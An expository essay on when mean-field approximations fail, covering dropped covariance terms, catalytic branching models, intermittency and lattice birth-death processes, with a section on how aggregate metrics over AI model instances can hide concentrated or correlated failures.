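# Mean-field approximations, rare clusters and the aggregate evaluation of AI agents

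## What a population average assumes

A mean-field approximation describes a large population of interacting agents by its averages. In it, each agent responds to the population's average state rather than to the particular agents near it. An agent here is anything whose state depends on the states of others, such as a molecule, a rabbit, a voter or a running AI model. Physicists devised the method to study phase changes in materials, and it is now routine in chemistry, ecology, epidemiology and economics because it replaces thousands of interdependent random processes with a few solvable equations.

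The mean-field approximation often works, sometimes better than expected, but it can also predict the opposite of what happens. *The importance of being discrete*, by Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues, describes a model of reproducing particles in which the averaged equation predicts extinction while simulated individuals survive in scattered islands. People who run AI systems now also rely on averages, taken over thousands of copies of one model, so what an average leaves out matters to them too.

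### The term that drops out

The density of a population is the number of agents per unit of space, such as rabbits per field or infected people per room. Densities cause problems because agents meet, and the number of possible meetings in a place is the product of two densities.

If twenty people, ten infected and ten healthy, are divided between two rooms, the average room holds five of each, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs of an infected and a healthy person. That count is right for each room if both groups are spread evenly. If all the infected people are in one room and all the healthy people are in the other, the averages are the same, but neither room contains any such pairs.

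For any two quantities a and b that vary from place to place,

average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + cov(a, b).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when a and b tend to be high in the same places, negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero when they vary independently. In the segregated rooms it is −25. A mean-field approximation drops this term, replacing the average of the product with the product of the averages. Because the formula above is an identity, the dropped covariance is the entire error.

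The simple mean-field approximation ignores correlations between agents because the exact equations form an endless chain. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread, shows that the equation for one person's average opinion contains the average of that person's opinion times a neighbour's. The equation for pairs then involves groups of three, and so on, so modellers have to cut the chain somewhere. Cutting it at single agents assumes that pairs are independent, which *Mean-field models of dynamics on networks via moment closure* (2021) identifies with the simple mean-field approximation. Cutting it one link later gives the "pair approximation", which keeps the correlation between neighbours but takes more work.

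The same simplification works for language models. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studies about 10,000 communities of language-model agents, most of them with 32 members. The agents exchanged messages about a two-sided question and revised their opinions over eight rounds. Thirty-two agents with two possible opinions each have about 4.3 billion joint configurations, and the exact equation tracks the probability of every one. The mean-field version reduces this to 32 equations, one per agent, by replacing an agent's average response to the pressure from its neighbours with its response to the average pressure.

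Computing the response to the average pressure gives a different result from averaging the responses, because the response follows an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at −1 and +1. Suppose the pressure on an agent is +3 half the time and −1 the other half. The average pressure is +1, and tanh(1) is 0.76, a fairly firm preference for yes. The average of tanh(3) and tanh(−1) is 0.12, which is barely a preference.

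### When dropping it is safe

Mathematicians know quite well when the covariance is small enough to ignore. In *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on large populations of learning agents, Carmona and Laurière (2026) require interchangeable agents, weak influence of any one agent on the others, and a large population. *Large-population limits of non-exchangeable particle systems* (2024) gives an exact test for interchangeability, which is that relabeling the agents leaves the dynamics unchanged. Weak influence matters because when many agents each affect another slightly, their individual fluctuations mostly cancel in the combined effect.

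A population average also assumes that contacts mix. Two agents that have just affected each other are no longer independent, and if they stay together the dependence builds up. Chemists call a solution "well-stirred" when rapid mixing destroys such correlations. A population is similarly called *well-mixed* when any agent is equally likely to meet any other. *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* (2019) pictures this as replacing the real network of contacts with one in which everybody is linked to everybody else.

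The theorem behind all this has the off-putting name *propagation of chaos*. "Chaos" here means only statistical independence, and the idea comes from Mark Kac's models of gases, as *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* recounts. Start a population of a million agents in independent states and let them interact. Interaction ought to make them dependent on one another, and strictly it does. But if each agent feels each other agent with a weight of one millionth, then knowing the state of one tells you practically nothing about the state of another. The independence present at the start survives to later times; it propagates. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) puts the result in terms of any fixed handful of agents picked at random: as the population grows without limit, the dependence among them vanishes. For a pair, in the notation of *Derivation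 of wealth distributions from biased exchange of money* (2021),

p₂(s₁, s₂) ≈ p₁(s₁) × p₁(s₂).

When the probability of finding one agent in state s₁ and another in state s₂ is close to the product of their separate probabilities, the covariance between them is close to zero and the mean-field step introduces almost no error. Carmona and Laurière report that, in favourable cases, the typical error of a population average shrinks as one over the square root of the population size, so a hundred times as many agents gives a tenth of the error.

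Sridhar and Kar (2021), in *Mean-field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions*, describe Thomas Kurtz's original guarantee as covering only a finite stretch of time and a population in which every agent responds to the whole. Real agents respond to a few neighbours. Sridhar and Kar prove that the simple approximation still works if the network of contacts is dense enough in a suitable sense. In their simulations of sparser networks, it may work well when the initial states are random, but it can be badly wrong when they are structured, for example when a block of neighbours starts in the same state.

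In *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010) compared mean-field predictions with simulations on 21 real networks. As expected, the theory predicted the synchronisation of oscillators very well on a Facebook network with an average degree (number of contacts) of 102, and very poorly on the US power grid, where the average degree is about 2.7. But a high average degree isn't always necessary, since the theory was also accurate for an epidemic on a map of the internet with an average degree of only 4.

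Their explanation is based on the degree of the neighbours. If my neighbour has hundreds of other contacts, my state hardly affects hers, so I can treat her as an independent draw from the population even if she is my only contact. I can't do that if she has only two other contacts. The approximation therefore works poorly for low-degree agents that link mainly to one another, which is a first hint of why small clusters matter so much.

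El and colleagues compared two rules for predicting the opinions of language-model agents. In one, each agent responds to the average opinion of its whole community; the other uses the network of friendly and unfriendly ties. Their score gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't, so a rule that always predicts no change scores 50. In predicting the next round's opinions, the average-opinion rule scored between 54 and 74 across four language models and two kinds of question, and the network rule scored between 75 and 86. The gap narrowed when both rules forecast all eight rounds from the opening opinions alone, with scores of 55–68 for the average-opinion rule and 61–77 for the network rule.

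Information about the network helped only when the rule represented the ties correctly. A plain average describes a structured community poorly, but it can still do better than a detailed description that gets the structure wrong. A cruder rule that included the network but gave friendly and unfriendly ties the same strength did worse than the average in six of the eight combinations of model and question type.

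### One hundred patches

A small example shows how large the missing covariance can become. Suppose there are 100 patches of ground with one individual in each. In 99 patches the population shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. In the remaining patch it grows at a rate of 0.5. The mean rate is

(99 × −0.1 + 0.5) / 100 = −0.094.

A population with a constant rate r changes by a factor of e^(rt) in time t. Using the mean rate gives 100 × e^(−1.88), or about 15 individuals, at time 20. The true total is 99 × e^(−2) + e^(10), or about 22,000 individuals, all but 13 of them in one patch.

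| Time | Total predicted from the mean rate | True total | Share in the growing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 63 | 72 | 17% |
| 10 | 39 | 185 | 80% |
| 20 | 15 | 22,040 | 99.9% |

At time 0 every patch holds the same number of individuals, so growth rate and population have no covariance and the mean rate is exactly right. At time 2 the forecast is still within about 1% of the truth, and an ecologist who checked it then would be reassured. But individuals accumulate where the growth rate is high, and at about time 5 the covariance becomes large enough to cancel the negative product of the average growth rate and the average population. After that, the total rises.

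The average growth rate over patches is −0.094 throughout, while the average over individuals at time 20 is almost exactly +0.5. Both figures are correct, but a correct average can still be a poor basis for prediction. The forecast depends on how many individuals experience each rate, and an average over patches does not include that information.

The example also shows what mixing does. Let each individual leave its patch at a constant rate and land in a patch chosen at random. If individuals leave at a rate above roughly 0.53, they desert the good patch faster than it can multiply them, and the whole population dies out, as the mean rate predicts. At a leaving rate of 1 the eventual decline is about 0.086 per unit of time, close to the 0.094 from the average. Below 0.53 the population eventually grows. So "well-mixed" has a concrete meaning in this case: movement has to outpace local growth.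 (The arithmetic treats populations as smooth quantities. A real lone founder in the good patch might die before reproducing, and then there would be no boom.)

Would it help to report the spread along with the mean? Sometimes. The general problem is what Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, calls the fallacy of the average, and mathematicians call it Jensen's inequality: when a response is curved, the average of the responses differs from the response to the average. Denny's illustration is an animal whose body is at 21°C by night and 31°C by day. Its average metabolic rate is lower than its rate at a steady 26°C, because the curve bends downwards in that range. The usual correction adds half the curvature times the variance:

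average response ≈ response at the average + ½ × curvature × variance.

For the 100 patches, this correction raises the forecast from 15 to 26, but the true value is 22,000. Denny warns that the formula can be substantially wrong when conditions vary widely, and one extreme patch in a hundred is close to the worst case.

Most errors of this kind are far milder. A study of crayfish, *Disentangling the influences of mean body size and size structure*, found that estimates from average body size overstated the nutrients that a population recycles by about 15% on average. The error can also go in either direction. *A Lagrangian model for drifting ecosystems reveals heterogeneity-driven enhancement of marine plankton* considers a patch of sea with two halves, where plankton grow faster with more nutrients but with diminishing returns. Suppose one half holds three times the nutrients of the other,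 and the growth rate estimated from the average nutrient level is 0.5 in convenient units. If the plankton are spread evenly, true growth is 0.47, because the rich half gains less than the poor half loses. If the plankton are three times as dense in the rich half, true growth is 0.53. Diminishing returns pull growth below the estimate and the covariance between plankton and nutrients pushes it above, so nobody can tell from the averages alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

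### Averages over AI instances

An instance is one running copy of an AI model with its own context and task. An aggregate metric is one number computed over many instances or runs, such as a pass rate or an incident rate. Most instances never interact, so a pass rate over them has no interactions to approximate and is not a mean-field approximation. It can still mislead by hiding how concentrated failures are, by giving a wrong forecast when growth or interaction is nonlinear, or by looking more certain than it is when failures coincide. These three problems call for different measurements.

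The simplest problem is that an average can hide concentrated failures. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the failures may be unrelated, or they may be every run of one unusual kind of task. The failure rate is 1% either way, but in the second case a customer who needs only that task sees a 100% failure rate. A breakdown by task would distinguish the two cases. El and colleagues find the same ambiguity in opinions measured from −1 to +1. A community average of zero can mean that half the agents are firmly for and half firmly against, or that nobody much cares. To tell these apart, they add a measure called conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions. It is 1 for a community split between +1 and −1, and 0.04 for one split between +0.2 and −0.2.

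Nonlinearity can make a forecast based on the average wrong even without a hidden cluster or contact between agents. Suppose half of a company's instances complete each step of a job with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.91. The average is 0.95, which gives a forecast success rate of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for a job of 20 steps. This is too low. The good instances succeed 82% of the time and the poor ones 15%, so the true rate is 48%. Where instances do interact, and a state can multiply as it passes between them, the error can grow with time as it did in the patches. The distribution of rates across instances, together with a record of which instances affect which, would reveal the error.

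Failures that coincide don't change the average, but they make it less reliable. Suppose 1,000 instances each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, a typical day has about 10 failures, give or take 3. If they all depend on one outside tool that breaks on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 fail on that day and none fail on the other 99. Adding instances doesn't solve this, because correlation keeps the variance of the average above a minimum however large the sample is. Carmona and Laurière make a similar point about mean-field models, in which random shocks that affect every agent keep the population correlated even when it is infinitely large. In their running example, a population of computers is under attack. Chance differences between machines average out, but a change in the intensity of the attack shifts the infected share of the whole population. Daily counts would reveal the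 problem where a yearly average could not, provided the records run long enough to include a bad day.

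## Reproducing particles and scattered catalysts

In the example of the hundred patches, the good patch did not move, so its inhabitants only had to stay put. Shnerb and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the good places move at random and the population has to keep up with them.

The model has two kinds of particle on a grid. A particles never die and only hop, moving to each neighbouring site at rate D_A. A site on a d-dimensional grid has 2d neighbours, so each A particle hops 2dD_A times per unit of time on average. B particles hop in the same way, at rate D_B per neighbour, and die at rate μ. A B particle also splits in two at rate λ for each A particle on its site. The A particles are therefore catalysts, since they make B particles multiply and are not used up. The B particles have no effect on the A particles or on one another.

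Shnerb and colleagues suggest that the particles can stand for molecules, carriers of a genotype, or investors looking for profit opportunities, with the opportunities as the A particles.

### What the continuum equation predicts

Write n_A and n_B for the average numbers of A and B particles per site. The continuum equation, which replaces separate particles with smooth densities, is

∂n_B/∂t = D_B∇²n_B + (λn_A − μ)n_B.

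The term D_B∇²n_B describes B particles spreading from crowded places to emptier ones, and it is zero when they start out evenly spread. The other term contains the mean-field step. It sets the birth rate to λn_An_B, as if the positions of the A and B particles were independent. The solution is

n_B(t) = n_B(0) × e^((λn_A − μ)t),

so the equation predicts extinction whenever λn_A is below μ.

Suppose λ is 4, μ is 1, and there is one A particle for every ten sites, so n_A is 0.1. The growth rate is then 4 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.6, and after 10 units of time only 0.25% of the B population should remain.

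But each site holds a whole number of A particles. If they are in random positions, with an average of 0.1 per site, about 90% of sites have none, 9% have one, and 0.5% have two or more. On a site with no A particles, the B particles die at rate 1 and never reproduce. On a site with one, their birth rate exceeds their death rate by 3. Hopping smooths out these differences in the continuum equation, but Moalem and Shnerb point out in *Unbounded autocatalytic growth on diffusive substrate* that it never does so for individual catalysts. However long the catalysts wander, their numbers per site keep fluctuating at random, and some sites always have more than the average.

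The islands of survivors in the simulations of Shnerb and colleagues formed around the A particles, and the B population in them grew exponentially.

### A colony that follows its catalyst

Each island has to survive after the catalyst that sustains it moves away. To show how, Shnerb and colleagues consider a single A particle in otherwise empty space.

While the A particle stays on one site, the number of B particles there grows at the rate

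λ − μ − 2dD_B,

which is births minus deaths minus departures. The departing B particles form a thin halo on the neighbouring sites. If the central site holds n of them and a neighbouring site holds n′, the neighbour gains D_B × n per unit of time from the centre and loses (μ + 2dD_B) × n′ to deaths and departures. Once the colony has settled into a steady shape, n′ grows at the same rate as n, so

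(λ − μ − 2dD_B) × n′ = D_B × n − (μ + 2dD_B) × n′.

Most of this cancels, leaving n′/n = D_B/λ. Each neighbouring site therefore has fewer B particles than the centre by a factor of λ/D_B.

When the A particle hops, it lands on one of these neighbours. The number of B particles on its site drops at once by the factor λ/D_B, which means that the logarithm of the number drops by ln(λ/D_B). This happens 2dD_A times per unit of time on average, so the colony's overall growth rate is

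λ − μ − 2dD_B − 2dD_A ln(λ/D_B).

On a two-dimensional grid with the same λ and μ as before, D_B = 0.25 and D_A = 0.1, the colony grows at a rate of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 between the catalyst's hops. The hops reduce this rate by 0.4 × ln(16), or about 1.11, leaving a growth rate of about +0.89. The catalyst stays on a site for 2.5 units of time on average. In that time the colony multiplies by e^5, or about 148, and the next hop divides it by 16, so it ends up about nine times larger. After 10 units of time the colony is about 7,400 times its original size, while under the continuum equation the population falls to 0.25% of its original size.

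A colony's growth rate does not depend on the density n_A. If the catalysts were ten times rarer, the equation would give −0.96 instead of −0.6, but each colony would grow just as fast.

Counting the A particles on each B particle's site would have revealed the error. The population's growth rate is always λ times the average of this count over all B particles, minus μ. The continuum equation assumes that the average is 0.1, but a growth rate of 0.89 requires about 0.47, so B particles have nearly five times as much contact with catalysts as the equation assumes.

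The colony formula is an approximation. It ignores B particles that hop back to the centre from the halo, which is reasonable when λ is much larger than D_B. Including them in the worked example raises the growth between hops from 2 to about 2.06. The formula also assumes that the colony recovers its shape before the catalyst hops again. Shnerb and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the formula and their simulation to hops that come too soon for the colony to recover. The colony can also shrink if the catalyst hops faster. With D_A at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the formula gives a negative value, −0.22.

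The formula also treats the number of B particles as a smooth quantity, although a colony that begins with one B particle may die out before that particle splits. Kesten and Sidoravicius (2003), in *Branching Random Walk with Catalysts*, credit Sorin Solomon with observing that a single A particle and a single B particle may still be enough for a colony to survive. If λ is large compared with the other rates, the B particle's descendants have a positive probability of following the A particle forever.

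B particles hop at random, yet their colony can follow a moving catalyst. *Adaptation of Autocatalytic Fluctuations to Diffusive Noise*, a longer paper on the same model by Shnerb, Bettelheim and colleagues, explains this by comparing two speeds. The edge of a growing colony advances in proportion to time, while a randomly moving catalyst's typical distance from its starting point grows only as the square root of time. The catalyst therefore almost never gets beyond the B particles.

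### Why the number of dimensions matters

If the colony formula gives a negative number, a lone colony dies out. A population of many colonies might still survive, because islands can merge and a B particle that loses one catalyst may find another. Shnerb and colleagues studied this possibility with the renormalization group, a method physicists use to work out how a system behaves on large scales. It involves grouping neighbouring sites into blocks, averaging over what happens inside each block, and finding the rates that describe the blocks as if they were single sites. Repeating this with ever larger blocks shows how the rates change with scale.

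Two rates matter here. One is the catalyst strength λ. The other is m = μ − λn_A, the net death rate in the continuum equation, which is positive when the equation predicts extinction. Let l be the logarithm of the block width and D the sum of D_A and D_B. Then

dm/dl = 2m − λ²n_A/(2πD)

dλ/dl = λ × [2 − d + λ/(2πD)].

The term 2m arises because a random walker takes four times as long to cross a block twice as wide, so the net death rate per crossing time quadruples with each doubling of the width. The term −λ²n_A/(2πD) lowers the net death rate by accounting for births that the continuum equation misses. These extra births occur because a B particle born on a catalyst's site is likely to meet the same catalyst again soon, which makes B particles more common near catalysts than they would be if the positions were independent.

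In the equation for λ, the 2 again comes from the longer time that an A and a B particle spend together in a wider block. The −d appears because a wider block has more sites, so the two particles are less likely to be on the same one. The term λ/(2πD) comes from repeated meetings of the same pair.

In one or two dimensions 2 − d is not negative, so λ keeps growing with scale. Eventually λ²n_A/(2πD) exceeds 2m, and m falls until it is negative. On that scale the system behaves as if births outnumbered deaths, however high the initial death rate. This is the basis for the claim in the title of Shnerb and colleagues' paper that "life always wins on the surface". In three dimensions the bracket is negative if λ is less than 2πD, so weak catalysts become weaker as the scale increases and the population goes extinct, although strong catalysts still become stronger.

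The algebra reflects the fact that two random walkers that separate on a line or a plane are certain to meet again. On a three-dimensional grid, the probability that they do is only about 34%, so a B particle that drifts away from its catalyst will probably never meet it again.

The argument requires a large system, because the blocks cannot grow beyond the size of the grid. When Shnerb and colleagues ran a simulation with the same rates on a system four times smaller, the population died out. In two dimensions the equation for λ can be solved exactly, and the catalyst strength becomes infinite at l = 2πD/λ. With D at 0.35, as in the worked example, and a weak catalyst strength of 0.1, that corresponds to blocks a few billion sites wide, so the argument does not guarantee survival on any smaller grid.

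Shnerb and colleagues exclude two cases, D_A = 0 and D_B = 0. Their renormalization argument relies on the catalysts fluctuating around a uniform background, which frozen catalysts (D_A = 0) do not do. Kesten and Sidoravicius study frozen catalysts and find that the outcome does not depend on the number of dimensions. An infinite grid has a site somewhere with enough A particles for B births to exceed B deaths and departures combined. Those A particles never leave, so the B population there has a chance of lasting forever.

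If the B particles cannot move, they have no halo, and a catalyst that hops leaves them all behind. Catalysts keep passing through each site, and the number of A particles there averages n_A over a long time. The number of B particles on the site therefore grows or shrinks at the long-run rate λn_A − μ. The continuum equation predicts the same rate, so the mean-field answer is right even though nothing has mixed the B particles.

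### Testing the claim that life always wins

Kesten and Sidoravicius wanted to check the claim with a rigorous proof. The renormalization argument uses a kind of continuum limit, so they found it hard to say what the claim meant for actual particles. They therefore defined survival of the B particles to mean that the probability of finding at least one of them at a given site does not tend to zero over time.

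They proved two results that seem contradictory. In one and two dimensions, the expected number of B particles at a site grows to infinity faster than exponentially for any positive rates. But in every dimension, if the death rate is high enough, each site eventually loses all its B particles for good, with probability 1. So on a plane with a high enough death rate, the expected population at a site grows without bound even though the site eventually stays empty.

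A single colony shows how this can happen. If the death rate in the worked example is doubled to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, the colony formula gives −0.11, so a typical colony slowly shrinks. That figure holds when the catalyst hops about as often as expected, which is 8 times in 20 units of time. By chance, a few catalysts will hop much less. If a catalyst never hopped, its colony would grow without interruption at 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of time.

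| Hops by time 20 | Probability | Final size, as a multiple of the starting size | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 485 million | 163,000 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 30 million | 81,000 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.9 million | 20,000 |
| 8 | 14% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Averaged over all possible numbers of hops, a colony ends up about 268,000 times its starting size, but the median colony shrinks to about a ninth of its starting size. Cases in which the catalyst hops at most once make up 0.3% of the total and contribute 91% of the average. Over longer times, the average grows at a rate of 0.63 while the typical colony declines at a rate of 0.11.

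This failure differs from the one in the continuum equation, where the mean-field approximation gets the average wrong because it drops a covariance. Here the average is exact, apart from the simplifications in the colony formula, but it is still a poor guide to what an observer would see. Correcting the mean-field error does not fix this problem. When death rates are high, the mean-field prediction of extinction is closer to the typical outcome than the exact expectation is.

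With many catalysts the effect is much stronger, because several of them can gather on one site. To show how fast the expectation grows, Kesten and Sidoravicius count only the B particles whose ancestors have never left a given site. On a line or a plane, every catalyst eventually visits that site, so the number of different catalysts that have been there keeps rising. It is very unlikely that all of them spend some small fraction of their time there, but the extra births when they do more than make up for the low probability. Each catalyst multiplies the expectation by a factor that grows exponentially with time, and the number of factors also grows, so the expectation grows faster than any exponential.

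Kesten and Sidoravicius prove extinction by fixing one history of the catalysts and following the paths that B particles could take through it. A path that met huge crowds of A particles all the way would produce explosive growth, but they show that such crowds are too rare and too scattered for this. In almost every history, the number of A particles met along a path grows only in proportion to its length, apart from paths too few to matter. The B population can therefore grow no faster than some fixed exponential rate, and it dies out if the death rate is higher than that.

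On an infinite grid, the B particles can vanish from any given site while their average number per site goes to infinity, because the average comes from a few very large peaks that grow farther apart. Mathematicians call this intermittency. *Singular parabolic Anderson models* (2026), a study of equations of this type, gives magnetic fields in turbulent astrophysical plasmas as another example. Gärtner and den Hollander (2006), in *Intermittency in a catalytic random medium*, show that when the B population is intermittent, sites with very high counts become exponentially rare but still account for nearly all of the average.

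Gärtner and den Hollander also showed that in three or more dimensions, whether the expectation explodes depends on the ratio of λ to D_A, which compares the catalysts' strength with their speed. In three dimensions the threshold is about 3.96. Above it, the expected number grows as an exponential of an exponential, and below it as an ordinary exponential, which a high enough death rate can reverse. The number of catalysts and the speed of the B particles don't affect the threshold.

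### What simulations show

Moalem and Shnerb tested the model on a ring of sites that started with an average of one A particle and 100 B particles per site. They set λ to 1 and both hopping rates to 2, then varied the death rate. A run ended when the B particles had died out or had reached 10^50. To handle such large numbers, the program used the averaged equations plus random noise on crowded sites, and counted particles individually only on sites with fewer than a million.

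The continuum equation predicts extinction whenever the net death rate m is above zero. On a ring of 128 sites, practically all of the 1,000 runs grew when m was below about 0.6 and practically all died out when it was above about 1.1. In between, the result varied from run to run. The continuum equation was therefore badly wrong over a wide range of death rates, though there was an extinction phase. Larger rings could withstand higher death rates because they were more likely to contain an unusually rich group of catalysts. This gain shrank as the rings got larger, which suggests that even an infinite ring can withstand death rates only up to some limit. Moalem and Shnerb accept that Kesten and Sidoravicius proved that this limit exists.

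Moalem and Shnerb also compared the average population with the typical one, which they measured by averaging the logarithms of the population so that a few huge runs could not dominate. At m = 1.1, with 200,000 runs, the typical population declined smoothly to zero. The average population rose, levelled off and declined only much later, because in a few runs the B particles multiplied enormously before dying out. Extinction times had such a heavy-tailed distribution that, as far as they could tell, the mean was infinite.

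At m = 2, the average and the typical population declined together. But Kesten and Sidoravicius proved that on an infinite line with the same rates, the exact expectation goes to infinity. The histories responsible are so rare that 1,000 runs will practically never include one. An average over runs can therefore be a poor estimate of the expectation, and it may agree with the typical run only because there were too few runs to include these rare histories.

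### How much better than average?

So the B particles do not always survive, which leaves open whether they survive more often than the continuum equation predicts. Kesten and Sidoravicius proved that for any death rate, strong enough catalysts keep the B particles going. For weak catalysts, they could not determine the death rate above which the B particles die out, or even rule out that they die out at every death rate, however low.

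Gärtner, den Hollander and Maillard (2010), in *Quenched Lyapunov exponent for the parabolic Anderson model*, fix a typical history of the catalysts and average only over the random behaviour of the B particles. Without deaths, the average number of B particles then grows at a definite, finite rate. They prove that this rate is strictly greater than λn_A whenever the B particles move, in any number of dimensions, including three. There is therefore always a range of death rates for which the continuum equation predicts decline but this average grows.

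In the worked example, the three calculations put very different limits on the death rate. The continuum equation predicts extinction at any death rate above 0.4, while the colony formula gives a single colony that can withstand a death rate of up to about 1.89. On a plane, no death rate is high enough to make the expected number of B particles die out. Of the three, only the colony formula comes close to describing a typical catalyst's surroundings.

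The advantage over λn_A depends on how fast the B particles move. It is zero when they stand still, because they cannot follow a catalyst, and positive as soon as they move at all. Erhard, den Hollander and Maillard (2013) proved in *The parabolic Anderson model in a dynamic random environment* that the advantage disappears again as the B particles' speed increases without limit, for catalysts that wander independently and for many other kinds of moving environment. Very fast B particles visit so many sites that each particle experiences the average number of catalysts. In the hundred patches, too, the average rate became accurate when movement outpaced local growth.

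Erhard and colleagues showed that the growth rate in a typical history and the growth rate of the expectation do not converge for very fast B particles, contrary to an earlier conjecture. In one and two dimensions, the typical growth rate approaches λn_A, while the expectation still grows faster than any exponential. Mixing therefore makes the mean-field approximation accurate for typical histories but does not reduce the influence of rare histories on the expectation.

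Birkner and Sun (2008), in *Annealed vs Quenched Critical Points for a Random Walk Pinning Model*, studied a single wandering catalyst and B particles that never die. In one and two dimensions, even the weakest catalyst produces exponential growth. *On the critical point of the Random Walk Pinning Model* (2009) attributes this to the certainty that the catalyst and a B particle will meet again. In four or more dimensions, the catalyst must exceed a threshold strength, which Birkner and Sun prove is higher for a typical path of the catalyst than for the average over all paths. Between the two thresholds, unusual paths make the average grow exponentially, but there is no exponential growth on a typical path. Expected and typical outcomes can therefore differ even with only one catalyst.

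The behaviour is simpler if the catalyst stays in one place. *Catalytic branching random walk* (2024) proves that when reproduction at the catalyst's site is fast enough compared with reproduction elsewhere, the proportion of the population at each site settles to a fixed value, even as the total population keeps growing.

### Growth without a ceiling

The model sets no limit on the size of a colony. B particles do not compete for space or food, and they do not use up the catalysts. A simulated colony can therefore reach 10^50 particles, which no population of animals or molecules on Earth could do.

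A ceiling on colony size would change the expected size far more than the typical size. If no colony in the table above could end up more than 1,000 times its starting size, the average would fall from 268,000 to about 146, while the median colony would still be at a ninth of its starting size. With a fixed maximum number of particles per site, the expected number could not go to infinity. The theorems about exploding expectations therefore have little bearing on populations that have nearly filled their space. A ceiling would have less effect on a colony's early growth around its catalyst, because that growth happens well before any shortage.

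Shnerb and colleagues acknowledge this in their longer paper, where they limit the model to times that are short compared with the time needed to exhaust resources or fill the available space. They also qualify the claim about surfaces. When they allow for the finite spacing of the grid, the renormalization equations for two dimensions have a region in which extinction is stable. In that region, a high death rate kills B particles before they can meet a catalyst repeatedly, which weakens the effect that was expected to prevent extinction.

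When space is limited, the averaged equation can err in the opposite direction. If the catalysts are spread uniformly and never run out, there are no rich sites for colonies to exploit. Chance fluctuations in the number of B particles then lower the effective growth rate, and a population can die out even though the averaged equation predicts survival. A real population with patchy resources and limited space is subject to both effects, and Shnerb and colleagues left open which would prevail.

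## Animals and molecules on a lattice

A lattice model with room for only one individual per site includes the shortage of space that the catalyst model leaves out. Johnston, Simpson and Crampin (2020), in *Predicting population extinction in lattice-based birth-death-movement processes*, simulated a standard version on a square grid. Each individual tries to move at rate P_m, tries to give birth at rate P_b and dies at rate P_d. For a move or a birth it picks one of the four neighbouring sites at random, and the attempt fails if that site is occupied. If S is the share of sites that are occupied, the mean-field equation is

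dS/dt = P_b S(1 − S) − P_d S.

The factor 1 − S is the chance that a site picked at random is empty. Births and deaths balance at S = 1 − P_d/P_b, so the equation predicts that a population persists whenever its birth rate is higher than its death rate. The movement rate does not appear in the equation.

### Birth beside a parent

A newborn occupies a site next to its parent, so an individual is more likely than an average site to have an occupied neighbour. The true birth term is P_b × [S(1 − S) − cov], where cov is the covariance between the occupancy of neighbouring sites. The average leaves out this covariance, which reduces births because attempts inside a cluster fail for lack of space. Around a catalyst, the omitted covariance produces extra births instead.

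Suppose that 10% of sites are occupied, the birth rate is 1 and the death rate is 0.6. In the mean-field equation, 90% of birth attempts succeed, so the population should grow at a rate of 0.3. But if individuals cluster so that half of a typical individual's neighbouring sites are full, only 50% of attempts succeed and the population shrinks at a rate of 0.1.

Movement undoes this if parent and offspring both move many times before either gives birth again, because their positions become almost unrelated. The effect therefore depends on the number of moves per birth. Dimaculangan, Smith and Yates (2026), in *Multi-stage volume exclusion models for cell proliferation*, simulated dividing cells with equal rates of movement and division. The cells grew in clusters, and in one version of the model most cells inside a cluster were stuck at the last stage of their cycle, with no empty site beside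 them to divide into. Dimaculangan and colleagues also simulated cells that check for an empty neighbouring site before dividing. These populations grew faster than those whose cells didn't check, as expected if failed births limit the growth of clustered populations.

Because the mean-field equation leaves out movement, it can also mispredict the outcome of competition. *Stochastic and deterministic modelling of cell migration*, a 2018 review, describes two species with equal birth rates and different movement rates. The mean-field equations predict that both reach the same density, but in simulations the faster species reaches a higher density.

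### Equations for pairs

The usual correction is the pair approximation, which gives the probability of each kind of neighbouring pair its own equation. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) sets up these equations for birth, death and movement. For example, two neighbouring empty sites become a half-occupied pair when an individual on a third site moves into one of them or produces offspring there. The rate of this change depends on all three sites, so the approximation assumes that the two outer sites are independent given the state of the middle one.

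A sparse population on a square grid shows how much this helps. Let q be the probability that a given site next to an individual is occupied. A birth creates a neighbouring pair, and the pair ends when either member dies or moves away. Set the death rate to 1, so that m, the movement rate, is the number of moves in an average lifetime. When the population is neither growing nor shrinking, the pair equations reduce to

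1/4 = q × [1 + ¾m(1 − q)],

and the birth rate needed to hold the population steady is 1/(1 − q).

| Moves per lifetime | Chance that a neighbouring site is occupied | Birth rate needed, relative to death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 15% | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.003 |

The mean-field equation gives a required birth rate of 1 in every row. This is nearly right with 100 moves per lifetime, but without movement the equation predicts survival for populations that are certain to die out. The pair equations also underestimate the required birth rate, which is about 1.65 in simulations without movement because clusters extend well beyond nearest neighbours.

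Modellers can also follow pairs of sites that are farther apart. *Exclusion processes* (2012), a study of cell movement, cites excellent agreement with simulations for models that track correlations over up to two or ten lattice steps. However, each distance needs its own equations, and the number of kinds of pair grows with the number of species. Counting empty sites, two species give six kinds of neighbouring pair, and five species give 21.

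### Extinction in a small population

Johnston and colleagues were interested in extinction, which equations for average density cannot capture even with a perfect treatment of correlation between neighbours. In these equations, with or without pairs, the density can approach zero but never reach it. A real population has a whole number of individuals, and once the last one dies it cannot recover.

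To separate this problem from correlation, Johnston and colleagues chose rates at which individuals move many times per birth or death. In one test, eight individuals started on 36 sites with a movement rate of 1, a birth rate of 0.02 and a death rate of 0.01. The mean-field equation predicts that the lattice settles at half full. Most simulated populations fluctuated around that level, but some died out by chance. Extinct populations cannot recover, so the average over runs fell further and further below the prediction as more died out.

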